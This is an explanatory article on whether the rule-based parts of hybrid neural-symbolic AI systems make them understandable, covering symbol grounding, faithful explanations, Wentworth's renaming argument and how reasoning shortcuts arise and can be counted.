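# Whether symbolic components make hybrid neural-symbolic AI systems understandable

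## Hybrid systems and the meanings of "understandable"

In a hybrid neural-symbolic AI system, also called neurosymbolic or neuro-symbolic, a neural network supplies symbols to an explicit symbolic part, such as a set of rules, which derives the output. A neural network has many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on examples. It can handle photographs, speech and free text, but nobody can tell from the parameters why it gave a particular answer. A symbolic program applies stated rules to named items, so a person can follow its steps. However, according to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), symbolic programs are brittle when information is incomplete, and their computations become intractable in complex environments.

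Early AI systems were largely symbolic and could explain their conclusions. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show users which rules had led to a diagnosis. Deep learning is much better at recognizing patterns but lost that ability, and hybrid systems are meant to do both. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that use symbolic structure to explain or constrain deep networks. It classifies 123 of these as hybrids, including 3 from 2017 and 28 from 2024. The category is broad, covering fuzzy-logic networks and neural decision trees, but the increase is clear enough.

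### From raw input to output

The simplest design is a pipeline. A neural front end maps raw input, such as a camera image, to symbols. These are named variables like "pedestrian", usually with a probability attached to each. A symbolic layer then applies its rules to the symbols to derive the output. The record of its steps, called the trace, serves as the explanation.

Adding two handwritten digits is the field's stock example, and Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, use it to compare three programming frameworks for hybrid systems: DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. The input is two images and the output is a sum. In DeepProbLog the network gives each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a short logic program defines addition. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two images, and the two readings are independent, then

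P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) · p₂(b), taken over all pairs of digits with a + b = s.

Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for "3" and 0.1 for "8", and the second 0.8 for "5" and 0.2 for "6". The sum 8 then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the sum 9 has 0.18, and 13 and 14 together have the remaining 0.10. The system answers 8, and the trace is "3 + 5 = 8".

Sinha and colleagues note that in most frameworks, the developer supplies only the correct sum during training, not the correct digits. The network has to learn what each digit symbol stands for from the sums alone, and it can learn a wrong assignment that still produces correct sums. Specialists call this a reasoning shortcut. DomiKnowS allows a separate training signal for each symbol if someone has labelled the symbols.

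The computer scientist Henry Kautz lists this pipeline as one of six neurosymbolic designs. In others, a symbolic search program calls a neural network as a subroutine (game-playing systems often work this way), a network calls a symbolic solver, or the developer compiles rules into the network's layers. The pipeline is the easiest to reason about because it has a clear boundary between the network and the symbolic component.

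The simplest kind of symbolic layer is a list of if-then rules. Stan and colleagues give a toy medical rule: if the patient is over 60 and smokes, then risk is high.

A logic engine goes further and chains facts and rules to derive new facts. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, uses the relation "greater than", for which the rule is that if one thing is greater than a second, and the second is greater than a third, then the first is greater than the third. Given that tower A is taller than tower B, and B is taller than C, an engine with this rule derives that A is taller than C, though no image shows A beside C, and its proof consists of the two facts and the rule.

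A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations. A graph might link a patient to diabetes by the relation "has condition", and diabetes to a complication by "increases risk". A system that predicts the complication can then show the path from the patient through diabetes to the complication as its reason.

Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a method as symbolic only if it has an explicit representation with defined operations, such as a query that a database can run or a proof that a checker can test. A language model's written reasoning is readable but does not meet this condition until an explicit operator executes or verifies it.

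### The claim of transparency

Proponents differ widely in how strongly they claim that the readable part makes the system understandable. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) has the boldest wording, calling symbolic representations "human-understandable by construction". But it adds that in NLProlog, which builds proofs from text, the scoring of textual similarity inside each proof step stays opaque. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024) state as an assumption of their approach that symbolic representation makes decisions more transparent and lets users understand and trust the outputs. d'Avila Garcez adds that an explicit description lets people ask what-if questions of a system and intervene in it, and counts trust through explainability among the aims of the field.

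In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) make an earlier, more careful version of this claim that is easier to defend. They grant that a large knowledge base, taken as a whole, may be no more explainable than a large neural network. But they argue that for a single decision, a knowledge base has a proof history showing why the outcome followed, whereas a network has only a record of how activation spread through it.

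The recent surveys attach conditions to the claim that symbolic components make hybrid systems understandable. Stan and colleagues believe that symbolic explanations are closer to human reasoning than highlighted pixels are, but they also write that "symbolic form alone does not guarantee interpretability", and they found few studies that tested explanations on people. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls hybrid systems typically "interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning stays within bounded complexity and the symbols have the same meanings in the neural and symbolic parts. Both conditions are demanding, and a developer who advertises transparency based only on the architecture has not shown that the system meets either of them.

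In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a Communications of the ACM article from the time of GPT-3, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, calls explainability a "non-issue". Asked whether networks need a specific mechanism for symbol manipulation, LeCun answers "Absolutely not!" The first reason given is that training a network basically requires every module to be differentiable, so that errors at the output can be used to correct earlier parameters, and discrete symbols do not meet this requirement. The second is that humans have no discrete symbols in their heads, only patterns of neural activity. LeCun does want networks that reason, probably by some form of constraint satisfaction, and does not mind if other people call that neurosymbolic.

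The argument from differentiability has not held up well. Marra and colleagues list it among the field's misconceptions. The front end needs a signal for which way to adjust, but a developer can get one without differentiating the logic, for instance by running a discrete solver several times on slightly perturbed inputs and estimating the signal from the differences between its solutions. The point about brains may well be correct, but it bears on whether a machine needs symbols to be capable, not on whether symbols help the person who has to check the machine.

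The Communications of the ACM article reports the "non-issue" remark without an argument for it. Marra and colleagues partly agree with the remark, since they regard explanations as optional where people already have sufficient trust in a model. Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin, in the same article, wants symbols for guarantees, for example that money removed from one account always appears in another. This case for symbols does not depend on explanation, since a bank could value that guarantee even if no customer read the rule.

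### Three questions in one word

"Understandable" covers several properties, which is part of the difficulty. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complained that many machine learning authors call their models interpretable without saying what they mean by it. For a hybrid system, three questions need separate answers: whether a person can follow the symbolic part, whether the symbols' names match what they represent, and whether the symbolic part produced the output.

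The symbolic part of a hybrid system is comprehensible to the extent that people can apply its rules, programs or formulas to new cases after studying them. Lipton's closest concept is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that rules have no automatic advantage by this standard, since an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model's size can also differ from the effort needed to follow it on a single case. A balanced decision tree with ten thousand nodes is far too big to hold in mind, but a single patient passes through only about a dozen of its tests. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb base their claim about single cases on this distinction. Stan and colleagues add that comprehensibility depends on the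 logical form in which the developer writes the rules, the number of conditions, and how the presentation groups and names them.

Whether symbols mean what their names say is a question of grounding, the link between a symbol and the things in the world it is supposed to stand for. Philosophers call the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Lipton's closest idea is decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This idea only loosely fits hybrid systems. An instrument measures blood pressure, and the number has a settled meaning before the tree receives it. In a hybrid system, a neural network supplies the value and a developer chooses the symbol's name, so the system can look fully decomposable on paper while its symbols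 track something other than what their names say. Mättas and colleagues warn that a well-formed rule or proof can support a wrong conclusion if the mapping that feeds it is wrong.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced a result. For a hybrid system, that includes whether the symbolic part produced the output. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which comes afterwards. Post hoc explanations can be useful, but they can also mislead, especially when their makers tune them to please. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

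In a strict pipeline, the symbolic layer produces the output. Marra and colleagues say that this layer's trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. Not every system in this literature is a strict pipeline. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, distinguishes methods in which rules constrain the output from methods that reconstruct a plausible reasoning path after the system has produced its result. For explanations of a trained network, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb insist on measuring fidelity, which is how accurately the extracted rules reproduce the network's behaviour, as opposed to how well they fit the data. Without high fidelity, they point out, an apparently excellent explanation may not explain that network.

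Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but there is generally no such proof for deep networks, and putting a logic program behind the network does not provide one.

### One machine, three failures

An invented example shows how a system can have some of the three properties without the others. A camera watches an industrial press. The neural front end turns each picture into two symbols, "hand inside" and "guard open". The symbolic layer has one rule, which stops the press if a hand is inside or the guard is open. Each time the press stops, the system logs the condition that held.

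Suppose every worker in the training pictures wore orange gloves, and the network has tied "hand inside" to the colour orange. Anyone can follow the rule, so it is comprehensible, and the rule does stop the press, so the log is faithful to the symbolic layer. But grounding has failed, because an orange rag stops the press and is logged as "hand inside", while a bare hand does not stop it.

The manufacturer retrains the network on bare hands, and the symbol becomes accurate. The new detector is slow, so the engineers let a second network stop the press directly from the picture. The rule now runs a moment later, only to fill in the log. The second network has also learned to stop the press when it detects smoke. One day, smoke appears while a worker's hand is in the press. The press stops, and the log prints "hand inside". The entry is readable and true, but the smoke triggered the stop. An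 engineer could discover this by forcing both symbols to "false" and showing the system the same picture. If the press still stops, the rule did not cause the stop.

Suppose the plant removes the second network, keeps the accurate symbols, and adds rules for new tools, materials and maintenance modes, with exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions, until there are four thousand rules. Every stop follows from the rules, and the trace of any one stop may be only five lines long. But no engineer can predict what the press will do with an unfamiliar tool. A safety inspector who wants to approve the machine, rather than investigate one stop, is not much better off than with a neural network.

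The log is little help in telling these machines apart, because it prints the same two words after the orange rag, after the smoke, and after a proper stop on the original one-rule design. Someone has to compare the symbol with the pictures to find the first fault, and change the symbols and watch the press to find the second.

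## Why a named symbol may not mean what its name says

When the industrial press stopped for an orange rag and logged "hand inside", its rule worked correctly. A rule engine only checks whether the string "hand inside" matches the same string in a rule, and it would behave identically if both strings were "k41". The words are there for people who read the log, and whether they match the image depends on the neural network that supplies the rules' input. Researchers were debating this gap between symbols and what they name well before hybrid systems became common.

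### The dictionary problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990), which begins by defining a symbol system. It consists of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer. Explicit rules, themselves strings of tokens, determine how tokens combine into longer strings, based only on the tokens' shapes. The whole system must also have a consistent interpretation in which its strings describe states of affairs. A thermostat does not qualify because the rule people might say it follows, "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", is not written anywhere inside it. The symbolic layer of a hybrid system qualifies, but in Harnad's view a neural network does not, because its connections do not separate and recombine according to a grammar.

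A system can meet this definition without containing its own interpretation. Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so every entry leads to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it with great difficulty. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts this way, drawing on their own language and on guesses about what an ancient culture would have written about. A person with no first language could not learn Chinese from the dictionary, even with the whole of Chinese literature added, and a purely symbolic program is in the same position.

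The programmer of a symbolic system is like a cryptologist who already has the translation. The programmer reads the rules as sensible statements about hands and guards, and can easily forget that their meaning comes from the reader. Harnad calls this effect the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors". A program for understanding scenes may answer many questions about who did what and why, yet turn out to have no information that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room.

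Harnad wanted to explain minds, so he set a demanding goal. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as intrinsic meaning, which does not depend on how anyone outside the system interprets it. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) finds the traditional challenge unsatisfactory, since it amounts to telling engineers that they will fail because an a priori problem is unsolved. Someone who only wants to understand a hybrid system needs less. A safety inspector need not care whether the press has any concept of a hand, as long as the symbol "hand inside" is true when a hand is inside and false otherwise. Harnad similarly allows in a footnote that an automated dictionary can do its job without intrinsic meaning, and that strictly speaking grounding is a problem for models of the mind rather than for AI in general. Even the inspector's requirement is hard to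 meet.

### A learned network under the symbols

Harnad's remedy is to ground symbols in two kinds of representation. Iconic representations are analogue copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. A system can lay one copy over another to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. It cannot identify both as horses this way, because there are too many such copies and they blend into one another. For that it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things people might confuse with them. "Horse" is then the name of whatever has those features.

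Once "horse" and "stripes" have this kind of support, the system can define new symbols from old ones:

zebra = horse & stripes

Someone who had learned to recognize horses and stripes but had never seen a zebra could identify one from this definition. Harnad thought the rest of a language could grow from an elementary set of names in the same way, with each new word inheriting the grounding of the words that define it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes this step as crucial for language models because it allows symbols to take their meaning from other symbols.

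To find the right features, Harnad proposes a connectionist network, the usual term for a neural network in 1990. The network receives the sensory copies and feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it names them correctly, much like a modern neural front end. It supplies the connection between names and objects that a purely symbolic program lacks, and the symbol system allows those names to be combined into descriptions, which the network alone cannot do.

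But if a network connects the symbols to the world, their meanings depend on what the network learned. Harnad writes that it learns from the "confusable alternatives it has encountered" and resolves the confusion only provisionally. Suppose every horse in the training pictures stood on grass, no other animal did, and the network learned to identify horses by the grass. It would get every name right in training, but its "horse" would mean something like "animal on grass". If "zebra" were defined as a horse with stripes, it would inherit this mistake, and a tiger in a meadow would satisfy the definition. The definition would still be readable, and it would be correct as a statement about real horses and stripes.

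Most pipelines also depart from Harnad's design. Harnad wanted the perceptual features underlying the symbols to constrain how the symbols combine, and he rejected a self-contained symbolic module with perception attached as a peripheral. In the digit-adding program, the logic receives only the digit probabilities, so if the network reads an 8 as a 3, the addition will not reveal the error.

Harnad offers two tests of whether an interpretation of a system's symbols is justified. The formal test is whether the system meets the definition of a symbol system. The behavioural test is whether it can tell apart, name and describe everything in the world that its symbols stand for. A developer who publishes a rule base supplies evidence only for the formal test, because the behavioural test requires someone to test the system on things in the world.

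### McDermott's warning

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about how AI researchers named the parts of their programs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him as writing that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and is likely to mislead himself most of all. A longer extract in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) includes his remedy, which is to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone can still believe that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

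McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a summary of McDermott's paper with the same title, explains that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. McDermott, who admitted to using such names himself, spends three pages on "is a", a link that programmers use to record, for example, that a canary is a bird. The phrase suggests that the program understands what it is to belong to a category, but the program has only the operations somebody wrote for that link.

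Mitchell finds the same habit decades later, for instance in IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Researchers also name benchmarks after the skills they hope the benchmarks test. Choosing English words carefully does not solve the problem, because words are symbols too. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people know what chairs are from experience of them, which a machine that receives only the word does not have.

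By McDermott's standard, a neural front end's output called "pedestrian" is a wishful mnemonic until someone has checked that the name fits. The front end's developer is worse off in one respect than the programmer of 1976, who had written the UNDERSTAND loop and could read the code to see what it did. The output's behaviour came from training, so the developer has no such code to read.

### The renaming test

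John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned the same suspicion into an argument against the common view that logic and probability models are interpretable while neural networks are not. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, uses a small model of the kind found in Judea Pearl's work on causality. The season affects whether a garden sprinkler runs and whether it rains. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model is a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. The probability of any complete situation is the product of the entries:

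P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(rain | season) · P(wet | sprinkler, rain) · P(slippery | wet)

It looks entirely transparent. Wentworth's test is to replace the names with random strings:

P(q7, m2, x9, d4, h1) = P(q7) · P(m2 | q7) · P(x9 | q7) · P(d4 | m2, x9) · P(h1 | d4)

A computer gets exactly the same numbers from both versions, and a human reader can still learn a good deal from the renamed one. Only d4 affects h1 directly, so a person who knows d4 learns nothing more about h1 from the other variables. The reader can also work out that m2 and x9 are competing explanations for d4. As an invented example, suppose that for some value of q7, m2 occurs with probability 0.5 and x9 independently with probability 0.2, and that d4 occurs whenever at least one of them does. Then d4 has probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Observing d4 raises the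 probability of x9 from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Learning that m2 also occurred lowers it back to 0.2. In the original names, a wet pavement is evidence of rain until someone finds out that the sprinkler was on, and this pattern of reasoning depends only on the structure and the numbers.

The reader cannot tell from the graph that the model is about a wet pavement. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. Even a reader who knows that the subject is a wet pavement cannot tell from the graph whether m2 or x9 is the rain, because they occupy mirror-image positions in it. Someone who knows the local climate might be able to tell from the probability tables, but that knowledge comes from outside the model. The surest method is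 to compare the value of x9 each day with whether it rained.

Wentworth says that connecting the internal parts of a model to things outside it is "exactly what interpretability is all about". Researchers who study neural networks count finding a neuron that responds robustly to trees as a success, because they then know what the neuron corresponds to. The equivalent task for a Bayesian network is to take a node, ignore its label and work out what it represents. Wentworth thinks this is just as hard, and concludes that people are no better able to check what a node labelled "tree" represents than what a neuron represents. On this view deep learning even has an advantage, because leaving nodes unlabelled accurately reflects how little anyone knows about them, whereas calling a node "sprinkler" gives people a false sense of knowledge.

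The argument is clearly right that the names do not affect the calculation, but it is less convincing on how little they help the person checking. If the values of "rain" come from a rain gauge and the values of "season" from a calendar, the names record where the numbers come from, and anyone can verify that. In a hybrid system the values come from a trained network, so the names do not record a source in this way. But a name still suggests what to test. An inspector can test a node called "tree" using pictures with and without trees, but would first have to guess what an unlabelled neuron might represent.

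A larger problem is that the argument treats interpretability as entirely a matter of grounding. Whether a person can follow the steps and whether those steps produced the answer are separate questions, and the pavement model does well on both even after the renaming. Several replies to Wentworth's post made versions of this point.

### How much the structure is worth

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought the post's point was true and important but its title was too strong. Suppose deep learning needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem and a probabilistic program needs M. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously more interpretable. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. Byrnes suggested that the title should have said that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". According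 to a further comment on the post, M may not stay small, because flexible probabilistic models would probably need about as many parameters as deep networks unless people understand the process well enough to constrain the model or the data are too noisy to support anything complicated.

For a hybrid system, M has to include the neural front end, because even a rule base with only five symbols may rely on a network with millions of parameters to decide whether "rain" is true.

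Wentworth conceded more to a commenter who argued that knowing a system's inference procedure is valuable. If researchers took a neural network apart and found it running a standard algorithm for Bayesian inference over an enormous graph, the commenter argued, that would be great progress even if nobody could interpret the graph. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly has that knowledge from the start. The commenter added that structure restricts the computations a system can perform, which reduces how much an inspector has to examine. Wentworth called the argument decent and partially accepted it, but noted that a Bayesian network without its inference algorithm is a circuit much like a neural network.

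*A new approach to interpretability* (2026) calls Wentworth's argument the standard objection to neuro-symbolic approaches on the forum LessWrong, and seeks a benefit of this kind for trained systems. It describes Sutra, a programming language whose programs compile into the same sort of numerical operations that a small neural network performs. A developer can train the compiled program and then write the trained parameters back into Sutra source code. Recompiling that source reproduces the trained behaviour to floating-point precision, and a developer can check this without knowing what any variable name means. So far this is a proof of concept for particular parameters. If it works more generally, it will guarantee a form of faithfulness, in that the readable program will describe the computation that actually runs, although the names in the program could still be wrong.

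A symbolic model can be large and still be intelligible. When one participant proposed that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful, a researcher in probabilistic programming gave as counterexamples the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software for producing images, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. These are too complex for any one person to understand completely, but in the researcher's view they are far more interpretable than learned networks. They are good examples because people wrote these programs piece by piece and decided what each variable would stand for as they went. Variables in large programs can still come to mean something other than what their names suggest, which is a common source of bugs, but a programmer can usually trace the change through the code.

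Byrnes agreed that such models are useful but doubted that they show much about learned ones. A model of the whole world would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It might be a billion times more complicated than the small learned programs that researchers can read today, and Byrnes saw no reliable way to attach English names to all its parts. Naming them automatically would not solve the problem, since someone would still have to check the names.

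These examples suggest that much of the apparent advantage of symbolic models comes from human authorship. One commenter on the post argued that a neural network is interpretable too if someone chooses the meaning of every neuron in advance and designs the weights to match. On this account, deep learning is hard to interpret because the network is learned rather than designed this way. The game-playing program AlphaGo combines a tree search with a neural network. *Limits to legibility* describes the tree search as naturally legible, because the argument for a move is a sequence of board states. The rules of Go define what those states refer to. The neural network that helps guide the search offers no comparable argument.

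Another commenter distinguished systems whose parts people optimize for jobs they have defined, such as finding the edges of a traffic lane, from systems trained end to end for the final result. Wentworth agreed that such distinctions make a probabilistic model more interpretable than a network for the same task, or let it handle a more complex task while staying equally interpretable. But Wentworth considered this a difference of degree, because in both cases the vast majority of the work is finding out how the internal parts correspond to the world. The commenter accepted this for learned models and was unsure whether the remaining difference is large.

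In hybrid systems, developers write the rules and name the symbols, but training determines when each symbol is true. Training with labels for the symbols gives each one a distinct meaning. Training an addition system only on correct sums does not, and researchers have proved that it can reward a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gets the sums right using symbols that don't mean what their names say. So a claim that a symbol's meaning is fixed by design needs evidence about how the system was trained.

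The 2025 forum question *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* cites HOUDINI, a system that searches for programs combining neural networks through standard list operations. It argues that this helps safety because people can understand how the networks are combined. Such a program might apply one learned function to each picture in a list and add up the results. If the renaming test changes the function's name to "f7", a reader can still see that the program treats every picture the same way and that the order of the pictures doesn't affect the total. But the reader can't tell from the program whether f7 counts pedestrians or umbrellas.

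Wentworth's argument therefore shows that readable rules are not evidence of what the symbols mean, but the rules can still help a person inspect the system. In the pavement model, an inspector can see from the structure that every conclusion passes through five quantities, and that a wrong "slippery" must come from a wrong "wet" or from one small probability table. The inspector can compare each quantity with the world instead of searching millions of parameters for something to compare. But if the front end has learned to report rain whenever it sees umbrellas, the comparison will expose the error only if the inspector includes some dry days with umbrellas or some rainy days without them.

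## How training on correct answers can produce wrong symbols

A reasoning shortcut can persist even when the training data is perfect, because it comes from the rules. If two symbols have the same effect on the output, a network trained only on correct outputs can confuse them without ever making an error that training would correct. By contrast, a front end that reports rain whenever it sees umbrellas has learned from an unrepresentative set of pictures, and a better set would correct it.

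### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2026 overview by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a simplified driving task. A neural network takes a dashcam picture and sets two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light". The symbolic layer has one rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Each training picture is labelled only with the correct action. Suppose the network learns to set "red light" when there is a pedestrian and "pedestrian" when there is a red light.

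| In the picture | Correct front end reports | Swapped front end reports | Action of both cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

Both cars act correctly in every row. But when a pedestrian steps out at a green light, the second car stops and logs "red light". An engineer who reads the log sees a sensible rule applied correctly, but the logged reason for stopping is false. The log still accurately records what happened in the symbolic layer, since the symbol "red light" did trigger the rule.

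Other confusions also produce correct answers. A front end could set "red light" for pedestrians and red lights alike and never set "pedestrian" at all. If it missed pedestrians altogether, however, the car would drive on when someone crossed at a green light, and training would correct the error. The front end therefore has to detect both pedestrians and red lights, but it does not have to tell them apart.

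The swap fits the table above even though the table covers every possible combination without errors. More familiar shortcuts, in which a network relies on a watermark, a background or the text printed on an X-ray, usually come instead from how somebody collected the data, as with the orange gloves in the pictures of the industrial press.

The confusion becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose a manufacturer puts the same front end into an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is in the way. With the symbols swapped, the front end labels a pedestrian in the road "red light", so the ambulance drives on. It would also wait at a red light on an empty street, because the front end labels the light "pedestrian". The same swap never caused a wrong stop in the car because the car's rule treated both symbols the same way.

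A shortcut, by definition, preserves label accuracy. It also preserves compliance with the rules, at least in systems that apply the rules when they compute the output. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts do no harm where people only want accurate outputs that obey the rules. Shortcuts do harm explanations and the reuse of symbols in new tasks.

A symbolic layer guarantees only that its output follows the rules for the symbols it receives, even if those symbols are wrong. The ambulance that drives at a pedestrian still complies with its emergency rule if the network's output is "red light, no pedestrian". The guarantee that money removed from one account always appears in another is safer, because account balances do not come from a trained network.

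### Why correct outputs cannot settle the matter

The prediction formula shows why training treats the two front ends alike. Write x for the input, y for the output and c for an assignment, meaning one complete set of values for all the symbols. If every assignment leads to exactly one output, a system such as DeepProbLog computes

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), taken over all assignments c from which the rules derive y.

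The formula for adding two digits is a special case. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of log P(y | x) over the training examples, where y is the correct output for input x.

Suppose the front end gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats them as independent. Three assignments lead to "stop", with a total probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If the front end swaps the two numbers, the total is still 0.92, so both versions get the same score when the correct action is "stop".

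More generally, the network's score depends only on the total probability of the assignments that give the correct output, so the network can move probability between those assignments without changing its score. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of two digits that add up to 10. Nine pairs fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and the label does not distinguish between them.

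Other examples may narrow the possible readings, since a network that reads each image separately has to read the same digit the same way in every sum. Suppose the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 2 as 4 and the 3 as 1, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 would force it to read the 5 correctly, and then the 4 as well. In the driving task, more pictures can't rule out either reading, because the rule gives the same action for both readings of every possible scene.

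In general, a front end achieves the best possible training score exactly when the symbolic layer derives the right output from its symbols for essentially every input. If the rules give the same output for several symbol assignments, more than one front end achieves that score, and even infinite data is not enough to determine which one is correct.

The overview compares two rules for a pair of yes-or-no symbols, A and B, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first rule computes 2 × A + B, which equals 0, 1, 2 or 3. Only one assignment of A and B gives each result, so a network that always gets the result right must have both symbols right. The second rule is "A or B", which is true for three of the four assignments. Most practical rules resemble the second, since people build these systems to turn a complicated scene into a simple decision such as "stop" or "go", and a network cannot recover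 the details of the scene from that decision alone.

Many front ends in this position cannot express uncertainty by giving each symbol a probability of about one half and still match the training answers, because they treat the symbols as independent given the picture. Suppose the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and the picture shows a pedestrian at a green light. If the network gives both symbols a probability of 0.5, the probability that neither holds is 0.25, so the car stops with probability 0.75 when it should be 1. To reach 1, the network has to give at least one symbol a probability of 1, and nothing in the training data determines which.

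*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the general pattern that a model with independent symbols commits to one of the interchangeable meanings without evidence favoring it. The overview also reports that affected systems tend to be very confident about badly grounded symbols. So adding a probability to a log entry, as in "red light, 0.99", does not make it more trustworthy.

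### Counting the shortcuts

The number of ways to go wrong follows from the rules and the training data, before anyone trains a network. Let g be the true assignment for a scene, β(g) the output that the rules derive from it, and α a map that gives the assignment the front end reports for each true one. A perfect front end has α(g) = g. A map is valid if it never changes an output on the training data, so every valid map except the perfect one is a shortcut:

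number of shortcuts = (number of maps α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved this theorem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). It covers only shortcuts that the front end can learn and that are deterministic, meaning the front end always reports the same assignment for the same true one. It also assumes that the picture determines the true symbols and that each assignment leads to only one output.

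*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) gives a simple formula for the number of valid maps when the network can learn any map and the training data include every assignment. The formula groups the assignments by output. In a group of n assignments, the front end may send each one to any member of the group, so there are nⁿ ways to map the group. The number of valid maps is the product of nⁿ over all the outputs.

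The smallest standard example is the exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A map can send each of the four assignments (00, 01, 10 and 11) to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. A map is valid if it sends every assignment to one with the same XOR. The assignments 00 and 11 give 0, while 01 and 10 give 1, so each assignment has two allowed targets and 2⁴ = 16 maps are valid. One of these is correct, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

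One of the 15 flips both bits every time, so 01 becomes 10 and 00 becomes 11. Its symbols are always wrong but still carry all the information. Another outputs 00 for both 00 and 11, and 01 for both 01 and 10. It gets half the assignments right, but its symbols don't distinguish 00 from 11 or 01 from 10.

The overview also has a driving rule with three symbols, in which the car goes only if a green light is lit, no red light is lit and there is no pedestrian. Of the eight assignments, one means "go" and seven mean "stop". There are therefore 1¹ × 7⁷ = 823,543 valid maps, about one in twenty of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible maps, and all but one of the valid maps are shortcuts. The front end has to recognize a clear road with a green light correctly, but it can report any of the seven "stop" scenes whenever the car should stop.

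Making a rule stricter does not necessarily reduce the number of valid maps. Under the simpler rule, "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", the green light is irrelevant, so two of the eight assignments mean "go" and six mean "stop". This gives 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 valid maps, fewer than before. The number is lowest when four assignments mean "go" and four mean "stop", which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. Only one of these maps is correct, so a network that can learn any map from three yes-or-no symbols has at least 65,535 shortcuts whenever the output is a single yes or no, whatever the rule.

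Gaps in the training data allow more wrong symbols. If the training pictures never show a red and a green light lit together, no label constrains the front end's output for such a scene, so it may output any of the eight assignments instead of seven.

These figures count the maps that the labels fail to rule out, not how likely a network is to learn any given one. Many of the 823,542 maps are bizarre. For example, one reports a pedestrian at a green light as an empty street with no light, but reports every other scene correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether networks tend to avoid such maps.

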